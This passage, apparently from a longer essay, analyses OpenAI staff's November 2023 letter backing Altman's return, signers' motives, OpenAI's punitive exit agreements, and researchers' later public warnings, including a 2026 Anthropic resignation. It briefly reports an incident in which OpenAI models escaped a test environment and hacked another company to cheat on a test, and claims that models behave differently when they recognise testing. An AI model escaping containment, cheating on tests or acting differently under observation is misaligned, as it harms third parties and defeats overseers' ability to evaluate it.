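The early reports also understated the number of OpenAI employees, which was about 770. The 505 signatories Swisher reported were about two-thirds of the staff, while 747 signatories were 97%.

Sutskever was among the signers. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides, and that morning he had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. By signing, he called for his own resignation from the board. He testified in 2026 that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and described his reversal as "a Hail Mary". It did not settle the matter, because the other three directors were still a majority of the four-member board.

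### What the job offers did to the staff's position

Other companies quickly offered these people work. On Monday Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, promised to match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned. On Tuesday Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told all of OpenAI's staff that they could have a role that "matches your compensation". CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says* quotes both offers and reports that a senior scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia was also looking for recruits.

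Such offers strengthened the staff's bargaining power by reducing what they would lose if they left. If a new employer matched the value of an employee's unvested units, resigning would cost her little, and Microsoft's publicly traded shares would be easier to sell than the units. The board therefore had more reason to believe that the staff would leave.

Leaving could still have been expensive for employees. Their vested units would have remained claims on the profits of a company that had just lost nearly all its staff, and a promise to match pay might not have covered those units. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had estimated it would cost nearly $25 billion to hire Altman, his managers and many of the employees while matching their salaries and equity, according to The American Bazaar. Spread over 770 people, that would be about $32 million each,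 although the leaders would presumably have received far more than the average. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the total at up to $29 billion.

Scott posted his promise to match pay the day after nearly everyone had signed, so it cannot explain most of the signatures. Microsoft's earlier assurance of jobs and the share sale may have influenced the signers. Scott's promise mattered mainly for whether the board thought they would carry out their threat.

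### Why the board gave way

At the end of Monday, the board was still holding out. One person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit.

Investors were meanwhile looking for ways to pressure the board. Several explored legal action, and some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which the Bloomberg report interpreted as one such way. According to the same report, Thrive was going ahead with the share purchase on the assumption that it could get Altman back, and his absence could put the purchase at risk. Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without him. Thrive declined to comment, and Bloomberg's account of its plans relied on one unnamed person, but Thrive's position was unusual either way because it was trying to bring Altman back while it was also the main buyer of the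 employees' shares.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return with a new board, as PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reported.

Investors alone had not achieved this. They had no vote on who sat on the board, and although they lobbied it all weekend, it appointed Shear on Sunday night. Beltran (2023) reports in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* that venture firms were still only weighing a lawsuit on Tuesday morning. Employees, unlike investors, could deprive OpenAI of the people it needed to operate.

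If the directors really believed that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, they might have accepted a mass resignation that scattered the staff among many employers. Microsoft's offer made that scattering less likely. Most of the staff would have resumed the same work under Altman, at a company that no nonprofit board controlled, and the directors would have lost their influence over that work.

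Toner's testimony supports this reading. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes her as saying that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together. Her testimony is among the most direct evidence available because she was one of the directors who had to decide, though she gave it two and a half years later.

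Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He testified that he made the job offers because employees were planning to leave en masse and he did not want them to start a separate company or go to rivals. However, according to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, which summarises court documents, Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary within a day of Altman's dismissal, two days before the letter appeared.

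Hetzner also thinks that Nadella forced the board to give in by guaranteeing jobs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, names both the staff revolt and pressure from investors. The order of events suggests that the letter was probably necessary, since the board had resisted until then, but that it worked because Microsoft had offered the signers jobs. Investors' threats of legal action and write-downs may have added to the pressure, but it is hard to tell how much.

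The employees therefore won a dispute in which the company's richest backers supported them. Staff who asked for an outside test that investors disliked could still find jobs elsewhere, but the largest investor would be unlikely to offer to hire them all as a group.

After Altman returned, The Information reported that the share sale was back on track and should close in December. CNBC reported, in an article that Newsio (2023) republished on 30 November, that his return had cleared the way for it. In February 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the sale was complete. The dismissal had delayed it by a couple of months, but the valuation was still the one investors had offered in October.

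### The new board and the WilmerHale review

Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat. OpenAI announced that Taylor had become chair and that the economist Larry Summers had taken the third seat. The signers had won the return of Altman and Brockman and one of the two directors they had suggested, but not the resignation of the whole board. Neither man got his board seat back at first. Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

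Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. It had also suggested 13 or 14 directors, according to The American Bazaar, but OpenAI initially chose none of its preferred candidates. Nadella had more success opposing candidates, objecting to one over ties to Google and another over ties to Amazon. He testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders because he did not think safety was the problem.

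Some employees disagreed about what the board needed. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety. Hetzner notes that observers considered Taylor and Summers friendlier to investors.

Taylor and Summers, of the new board, oversaw the outside inquiry that Shear had promised. On 8 December they announced they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted.

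WilmerHale concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and that their public statement had described their reasons accurately. It found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision. The board had the authority to dismiss him, the firm concluded, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not foreseen how much the decision would destabilise the company.

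This review was independent of Altman's management, but the two directors who oversaw it got their seats through the agreement that brought him back. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Still, the summary does not entirely favour Altman, since it confirms that the old board had given its real reason for removing him.

The finding on safety is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's report, in which he complained about the conditions for developing safe AI. The two accounts may be compatible, because directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them cannot properly oversee safety, even if no particular product has alarmed them. McCauley's testimony supports this reading. She described doubts about Altman's honesty and a fear that the board was losing meaningful oversight just as the risks were about to grow.

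After the review, Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors from outside the company. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns.

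## Why OpenAI's employees signed

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the letter of November 2023, but it is hard to tell why from the signatures alone. Some signers stood to make a lot of money from the coming share sale. Others may have feared for the company, resented the board's silence, or worried about what Altman would do if he came back and found their names missing. The evidence of their motives consists of interviews and testimony from a handful of people, private messages that became public in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, and a few anonymous remarks to journalists.

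Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, cited several of these motives. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she said that people inside the company heard early on that either Altman would return at once, with no accountability and a board of his own choosing, or the company would be destroyed. Toner thought this led many people to support his return, some because they were about to make money in the tender offer and others because they loved their team, feared for their jobs or cared about the work.

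Other outcomes were possible, including the compromise that ended the dispute. Ilya Sutskever confirmed in testimony that the directors had also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Sutskever was "not excited" about the idea. If most employees did not know about the merger talks, they had to choose between the two options they had heard about.

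### Anger at the board and loyalty to Altman

The signers said they signed because of how the board had removed Altman and Brockman. SemiAnalysis noted at the time that the directors had not explained their decision even inside the company. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

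Murati knew far more than most of the people who signed. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes a list of complaints about Altman's management that Murati wrote in September 2022 and apparently shared with him. By some accounts she also gave Sutskever much of the material for his report to the board. In the early hours of Monday she texted Altman that the directors had given her "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Yet she was the first person to sign the letter. A lack of reasons therefore cannot explain why she signed, although she may have found the reasons too weak. She testified that her complaints were entirely about management and that she had wanted Altman to stay.

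Most of Murati's colleagues knew much less than she did. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. Employees therefore saw the board remove a successful chief executive for reasons it did not share, and they did not know that one of their own leaders had supplied some of those reasons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that by Monday morning he had nonetheless thought the board should probably resign, because it had lost too much credibility with the staff. OpenAI had fired him by the time of the interview, and he had little reason to make the signers look good. His account is fairly strong evidence that frustration with the board extended beyond Altman's supporters.

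Loyalty to Altman is harder to judge from what people did in public. On Saturday night, according to SemiAnalysis, most employees publicly declared support for him and Brockman, many by posting a heart online. Murati joined in, so these posts are a poor guide to people's private views of Altman. The resignations of three senior researchers on Friday are better evidence, because they came before anyone had written a letter or Microsoft had offered work to the whole staff. But these were three people out of about 770, and they may have expected Altman to start something new that they could join.

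### Money and the survival of the company

An anonymous employee told Business Insider, "Sam Altman is not the best CEO, but millions and millions of dollars and ..." DailyAI relayed the remark second-hand in December 2023, along with reports that few employees wanted to work at Microsoft. They thought it was slow and bureaucratic, and many had left large companies to get away from that. They also expected to lose money by moving, since they would miss the chance to sell their OpenAI equity at the new valuation.

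According to the same account, staff were prepared to leave but would have preferred to join other AI start-ups rather than Microsoft. That is difficult to reconcile with the former employee's claim that the threat was a bluff, though both may be accurate about different people. In either version, the signers hoped not to carry out their threat and wanted OpenAI to remain intact.

Murati and Sutskever both testified in 2026 that they signed to help the company survive. Murati said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Messages from the time support her account. Field quotes a text from that Monday in which she asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a public statement that would bring the team together. She worried about losing researchers to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, or to Elon Musk, who had his own AI company. Sutskever's testimony also matches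 his written promise that day, reported by Fortune (2023), to do everything he could to "reunite the company".

Sutskever also had a lot of money at stake. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports that he valued his holding at about $5 billion in November 2025. OpenAI was then worth about $500 billion, so he owned roughly 1% of it. The same share would have been worth $860 million at the price investors were offering in 2023.

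He had voted to dismiss Altman despite his equity. Either the equity did not determine his vote, or he did not foresee how the vote might affect its value. The second explanation is plausible, because he testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and had not at first known about the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans. By the time he signed, he believed the company would be destroyed if he did not, which would also have wiped out most of his fortune.

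The share sale alone cannot explain all the signatures. New employees had to wait a year for their first units to vest, so anyone who had joined since the previous November probably had nothing to sell. OpenAI had grown quickly since the release of ChatGPT and almost certainly had many more than 23 of these new employees, yet only about 23 people had not signed by Monday night. Most of the new employees must therefore have signed without expecting any cash from the sale. But they still had unvested units, which would lose their value if the company fell apart.

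### Fear of Altman and pressure from colleagues

Toner thinks the press paid too little attention to how afraid people were of opposing Altman. She told The TED AI Show that employees had seen him retaliate against critics, sometimes including themselves. When colleagues began calling for his return, she said, people who'd had bad experiences with him found it very hard to object, because he might make their lives miserable if he kept his job. She also said that two executives who brought complaints to the board that October had not felt comfortable doing so earlier, and had since played down what they told the board.

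This explanation is plausible, although Toner has an interest in it because it makes the staff's near-unanimity look less like a judgment on her decision. With 97% of the staff on the list, anyone could work out who had not signed. Those who refused would also probably end up working for Altman, because he would run OpenAI if the board gave in and Microsoft's new group if it did not. To avoid him, they would have to find a job elsewhere or stay at a company that nearly everyone else had left.

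Some of the pressure to sign may have come from the top. According to Field, the night before the letter appeared, Altman, whose job was in dispute, texted Murati, the staff's most senior manager, to ask whether it was time to send it to the board. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit. On Monday morning she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that Sutskever had "signed our petition". These messages do not show that either Altman or Murati pressed anyone to sign, but employees may have felt they were expected to because Murati's name was first on the list.

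Aschenbrenner said he was pressured to sign but did not say by whom. He named two senior people who also refused: Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher, and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever. Aschenbrenner belonged to that team, which worked on keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. Aschenbrenner, Karpathy and Leike had all left OpenAI by June 2024.

The departures of Leike and Aschenbrenner are weak evidence of retaliation. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Leike resigned because he thought management had denied his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI told staff that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking, which he disputes. He says the company also cited a memo about poor security that he had sent to the board. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security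 concerns to board* reports that, before he was fired, a lawyer asked what he had been doing during the board dispute and questioned his team's "loyalty to the company". If his account is right, OpenAI still cared months later about which side people had taken. But his firing cannot have influenced the signers, who could not have known in November that it would happen.

### Why someone who agreed with the board might still sign

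An employee could have thought the board was right to dismiss Altman and still have had good reason to sign. Each colleague who threatens to leave makes staying less attractive to her, since she would have fewer people to work with and her employer would be less likely to survive. Once enough of them have threatened to leave, she may be better off leaving too.

Take two hypothetical employees who both agree with the board. The first cares only about the value of her units, which are worth $2 million, half of them vested. The second cares only about OpenAI's mission, and rates each outcome from 0 to 10 by how much her own work could do to make AI safe. Suppose for now that the board will not give in and that people keep their word, so signers leave for Microsoft and everyone else stays.

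| | Few colleagues leave | Nearly all colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
| **She refuses and stays** | Shareholder: $2 million; mission: 8 | Shareholder: $0; mission: 1 |
| **She signs and leaves** | Shareholder: $1 million; mission: 3 | Shareholder: $1 million; mission: 4 |

If the shareholder leaves when few others do, she keeps her vested units and loses the unvested half. If nearly everyone leaves, all her units become worthless, but Microsoft gives its new staff shares to replace the unvested half. The mission-minded employee can do most at an intact lab under a cautious board. If the lab empties, she can do almost nothing there, however good the board is, and would be more useful at Microsoft with her old colleagues than without them.

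Both women should stay if few colleagues leave and go if nearly all do. Let p be the probability that nearly all leave. The shareholder expects $2(1 − p) million from staying and $1 million from leaving, so she should leave if p is above one half. The mission-minded employee expects a score of 8 − 7p from staying and 3 + p from leaving, so she should leave if p is above five eighths. By Monday afternoon more than 90% of the staff had signed, and anyone who believed them would have put p well above both thresholds.

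Yet both women would be better off if everybody stayed. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Each person wants to do what the others do, and the group can end up with the worse result because nobody can safely hold out alone. A determined minority can bring this about. Suppose that 40 of 100 employees sign because they want Altman back, another 30 sign once 40 have, and 27 more sign once 70 have. The letter then has 97 signatures, although 57 of the signers would have been content to stay if the first 40 had.

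Expectations matter so much in this situation that a few prominent people can decide the outcome. Toner made much the same complaint in her testimony, saying that Murati had waited to see which side would win and "didn't realize that she was the wind". By signing first, Murati gave everyone below her reason to expect others to follow. Anyone who told employees that the only alternative to Altman was collapse had a similar effect, because people who expect a company to collapse are more likely to leave it.

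The argument has a gap, because signing did not commit anyone to leave. An employee could have refused to sign, waited to see whether her colleagues left, and then taken one of the jobs that Microsoft had promised to everyone. Signing could only make the board a little more likely to give in. If the board gave in, the shareholder would keep her $2 million instead of getting $1 million at Microsoft, so if her signature raised the chance of that by a tenth of a percentage point, it was worth $1,000 to her. The mission-minded employee would also gain if she thought she could do more good at OpenAI under Altman than at Microsoft.

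These gains are small, but employees also had little to lose by signing. An employee who agreed with the board might have felt uneasy about helping to remove it, but if she believed her colleagues would leave, she would have expected the board to lose its influence whether or not she signed. A mild fear of Altman, or a reluctance to let her team down, would then have been enough to make her sign.

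Sutskever's behavior largely fits the argument. *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he supported Altman's return only after Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff and most of them had threatened to leave. Nothing in his testimony suggests that he had changed his mind about Altman.

### Concern for safety

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, is the closest real counterpart to the mission-minded employee. She testified in May 2026 that she had signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought less focused on safety. Signing a threat to join Microsoft makes sense as a way to avoid that outcome if she expected her colleagues to leave unless the board gave in.

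For someone with Campbell's priorities, the decision depended on how much safety work would remain possible at OpenAI once Altman was back, and she could only guess at that. She had doubts about the new directors, and The Mendocino Voice reports that she saw the company turn from research towards commercial products over her years there. She left at the end of 2024, after learning that OpenAI was going to dissolve her team, because she saw nowhere else in the company to do the work she wanted. She may still have been right to sign, since Microsoft might have been worse.

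Others who worried about safety refused. Leike did not sign, although Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with him, did. Aschenbrenner objected that the letter did not call for an independent board, which he considered basic to running a company properly. The signers had asked for two independent directors, though one of their candidates was close to Altman. Aschenbrenner's objection is fair if he meant that a board chosen to please the chief executive would not be independent.

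These people all cared about safety but disagreed about which outcome would serve it. Signing therefore does not prove that an employee was indifferent to the mission, and some of those who refused may have done so for reasons other than safety.

### Why the motives are hard to tell apart

Almost every motive favoured signing. If OpenAI fell apart, employees would lose their equity, team, jobs and whatever influence they had over how the company developed AI. If Altman came back, they would keep most of these, and the share sale would probably go ahead. Employees who cared only about money and employees who cared only about the company's work would both have signed, and both could truthfully have said they wanted to save OpenAI.

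Separating the motives would require comparing employees who had a lot of equity with those who had little, but nobody has published data that match signatures to holdings. Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign fits a financial explanation, since he still had not reached his first vesting date when OpenAI fired him in 2024 and so probably had nothing to sell in the tender offer. But Karpathy and Leike also refused, although they were senior enough to have had much more at stake, and three people are too few to settle the question.

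The order in which people signed might help a little in judging their motives. Those who signed in the first hours could not yet know that nearly everyone would join them, so conviction probably explains more of the early signatures than the afternoon ones. But some people may have signed later only because they saw the letter later.

The witnesses had interests of their own. The American Bazaar reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, confirmed under cross-examination that he had a stake worth more than $10 million. The reported part of his testimony was about a quarrel with Musk in 2018, but anyone with that much equity has a reason to present the company's history favourably. Sutskever's stake was several hundred times as large. He and Murati had also each founded AI companies since leaving, while Toner and Tasha McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats.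 People who have two true reasons tend to give the one that sounds better. The witnesses who had signed gave respectable motives under oath, and the employee who spoke most plainly about money did so anonymously.

In an Economist article quoted by Hetzner, Toner and McCauley concluded from the affair that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They could be right even if most of the staff did not sign for money. In the example of 100 employees, 40 determined people were enough to bring in 57 others. If those 40 were thinking of their shares, money would have decided the outcome even though most of the signers had other reasons. If the 40 instead admired Altman or were furious with the board, the final count would have been the same.

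## Losing shares for speaking out: exit agreements, Kokotajlo and Coxon

Employees who resign from a technology company normally lose their unvested shares and keep the vested ones. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested shares too. The staff who threatened to resign in November 2023 had job offers from Microsoft and the support of a popular chief executive. An employee who left because she distrusted that chief executive had neither, and she also had to decide whether to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

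### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI's terms required departing employees to sign a release of claims, which is ordinarily a promise not to sue. The separation letter, which Hasnain quotes from documents obtained by the news site Vox, gave them 60 days to sign "in order to retain" their vested units. OpenAI's release also included a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company, and a non-disclosure clause that covered the agreement itself.

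Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed these terms, wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Former employees who signed could still lose all their vested equity if they later criticised OpenAI. Because they could not mention the agreement, outsiders could not tell whether they were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

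In two cases that Piper reviewed, departing employees had only seven days before their exit papers expired, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time.

OpenAI could also put pressure on people without cancelling their units. When one former employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company warned that anyone who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. These sales were almost the only way to get money for the units. If OpenAI had barred the hypothetical engineer from selling her 10,000 vested units to SoftBank for $2.1 million, she would still have owned them, but she would have had no cash from them and no idea when she might get any.

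### The disclosure and the company's reversal

Piper published her first story on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day in a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation", but said he had not known about it and was embarrassed.

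A second Vox story the following Wednesday made it harder to believe that Altman hadn't known about the provision. According to Business Insider, Vox found that he had signed incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handled staff equity. The documents gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' units or stop them from selling. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. But Kwon had signed the separation letter that contained the 60-day condition.

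Altman may have signed without reading, since chief executives sign many long documents. Kwon's explanation is weaker than Altman's, because the letter stated the condition in one plain sentence. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later wrote in a declaration filed with a brief in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the company's practices and how involved he was in them, as Fortune (2025) reported. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

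Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement to release them from the non-disparagement clause and assure them that it would not cancel their vested equity. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Some observers doubted that the message had reached everyone, but they could not easily check because anyone still under the old terms was not allowed to say so.

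The promise not to cancel units did not cover who could sell them. In June 2024, OpenAI announced that the limit on sales in tender offers would be the same for everyone. It had previously been lower for former staff. Current staff still had priority in the SoftBank sale that December.

OpenAI set a lower limit on share sales by former staff and warned leavers that refusing to sign could cost them their equity or their chance to sell. But Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, reports Altman's statement that the company never carried out the threat to cancel vested units. There is no publicly documented case of OpenAI doing so, or of it keeping someone out of a sale purely for refusing to sign. The threats could still work because leavers had to decide whether to sign before they knew what OpenAI would do.

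Almost everyone who owned OpenAI units gained from the reversal, including people with no interest in safety. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and a company that recruits with large equity awards needs candidates to trust that they will keep them. Employees who ask for outside testing cannot count on their colleagues' financial interests in the same way, so the speed of the reversal is weak evidence that OpenAI's staff can quickly win other concessions once a dispute becomes public.

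### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024. He said he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He refused to sign the exit papers because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company.

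Kokotajlo said his vested units were worth about $1.7 million and made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He expected to lose them and at first described them as money he had given up. The forfeiture effect usually concerns unvested equity, but in his case it extended to equity that had already vested.

Kokotajlo kept his vested units because OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel them a few weeks later. His refusal is still just as informative about his motives, because he expected to lose the units when he made the decision. But his case is a misleading example for someone considering the same step at another company, because she may not have a journalist investigating her employer's contracts at the right moment.

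Because Kokotajlo had refused to sign, Piper had a named former employee who could publicly confirm what leaving without signing had cost him. Those who had signed could not even acknowledge their agreements. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how quickly AI might develop.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

More than two years later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, gave up equity in a more ordinary way, by leaving before it vested. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first post by 13 September.

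Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text and other data. He had helped make models more capable, and labs compete hardest to hire people with that kind of skill. Most of the prominent researchers who had left labs with public warnings had worked on safety, so his warning is some evidence that worry about risk extends beyond the safety teams.

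Coxon left Anthropic with no shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any stock vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. TechSpot reports that he moved from OpenAI in July 2026, which would have left him about four months short of vesting rather than two.

Nobody has published the size of his grant. Suppose it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, with the first eighth vesting after six months. If he had waited two more months, he would have received that eighth, or $500,000. He also gave up the other $3.5 million, but he would have had to work until 2030 to earn it, and a rival lab might have paid him as much for the same years. So the $500,000 is the better measure of what he lost by leaving in September instead of November, though a researcher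 who leaves the industry altogether loses much more.

The shares might also soon have been easier to sell. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming to list on the stock market as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon's first shares would have vested a few weeks later.

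He still had equity in OpenAI. This complicates his claim to have nothing to gain, because a warning that damaged Anthropic might help OpenAI, its main rival. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. He wrote that its staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while he thought people at Anthropic understood them well. He also suggested a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, which would probably reduce the value of both companies.

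### His reasons, and what he had not seen

Coxon told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he had concluded AI progress was speeding up and was not under control. These conclusions, rather than any single discovery, led him to leave. As evidence that progress was speeding up, he cited AI's recent results in mathematics. He feared that if AI became as good at AI research, each model would help build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. To show that progress was not under control, he cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

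Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would force it to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight in future. His claim that Anthropic was not acting responsibly is consistent with this if he thought it irresponsible to take part in the race at all. He thought the company was "locked in a race to get there first" because it believed nobody else would act responsibly.

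His complaint therefore differs from a whistleblower's report of a broken rule, which an inspector could confirm by finding, say, a skipped test. Coxon wanted the leading companies at least to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, and outside testing was not his central demand. But he also said that models now recognise when people are testing them and reason about it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even independent testers may get a falsely reassuring result.

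### The colleagues who backed him and Anthropic's reply

Three researchers still employed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. (*'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, gives his figure as under 10%, but the other accounts that quote his post give it as more than 10%.) He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

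Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". Marks said they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

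These statements are in some ways more useful evidence than the resignation. Hubinger and Marks held senior positions and spoke weeks before a planned stock market listing, when anyone with shares in the company had a reason to avoid alarming investors. They still had their jobs and could keep arguing for more caution inside the company.

But they may not have risked much. Anthropic's managers had been warning about similar dangers for years. When CNN asked for comment, the company directed it to a follow-up post in which Hubinger noted that Anthropic had judged the danger from present models small in its own risk report. According to paddo, Anthropic also told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. An employee who repeats a fear the chief executive also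 holds is in little danger of losing her equity, and would risk more by demanding something he opposed.

Amodei did disagree with Coxon about what to do. In an essay published the day before that remark, he wrote that slowing the pace of AI did not mean halting training. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement with Coxon about the danger "cost nothing and changed nothing". paddo wrote this within a week of the resignation, too soon to know whether the agreement would influence later decisions. But it is a fair description of the agreement itself, since Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the danger but not the ban Coxon had suggested.

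### What critics made of the warning

Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do about the danger. That is a little unfair, because Coxon suggested a temporary ban, though he did not explain how it would work.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, AI researcher Goertzel (2026) disputes the account of Coxon as a programmer gradually alarmed by his own work. He reports that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, and received a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a major funder of effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and often prioritizes risks from AI. Goertzel concedes that the records of the scholarship's exact amount no longer seem to be public. He believes Coxon already considered AI dangerous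 when he entered the industry and timed his exit for effect.

Coxon had clearly prepared the announcement, since the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo. People often brief a newspaper before an announcement, and this does not make the announcement false. His earlier views matter more, because if he already expected AI to be dangerous in 2021, outsiders can learn less from his resignation about what he saw at the labs. It would also be harder to explain why he spent three years making models more capable, which he told Booth he "definitely" regretted.

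Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. If talk of extinction raises the share price, employees who own shares profit from repeating it. Coxon's loss of his Anthropic equity is a good answer to this suspicion about his warnings on Anthropic. It only partly answers it for OpenAI, whose shares he kept, and doesn't address colleagues who still own Anthropic stock. Axios' reporters, who had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, found them increasingly worried and thought it reckless to dismiss them.

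### How much a sacrifice adds to a warning

Giving up money to issue a warning makes the warning more credible because insincere people are less willing to do so. Suppose half of the people who issue such warnings are sincere, and 60% of the sincere ones would give up most of their wealth to do it, compared with only 5% of the others. An observer who sees someone make that sacrifice should raise her estimate that the person is sincere from 50% to about 92%.

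But people can be sincere and wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that sincere warnings turn out to be correct 30% of the time and insincere ones 10%. The sacrifice might then raise the chance that the warning is correct only from 20% to about 28%. Kokotajlo's refusal is therefore strong evidence of what he believed, but much weaker evidence about the danger itself. The support of Coxon's colleagues is better evidence of accuracy because they had access to some of the same information, though they may also share the same mistakes.

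A sacrifice is also less convincing if the speaker gets something else in return. Coxon gained a large audience and told Booth that he hoped to do public work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. But this kind of attention was hard to predict. Jan Leike's critical posts on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got about 6 million views, while Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Lichtenberg points out that popularity can lead to more popularity, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that his claim was more credible than Sharma's.

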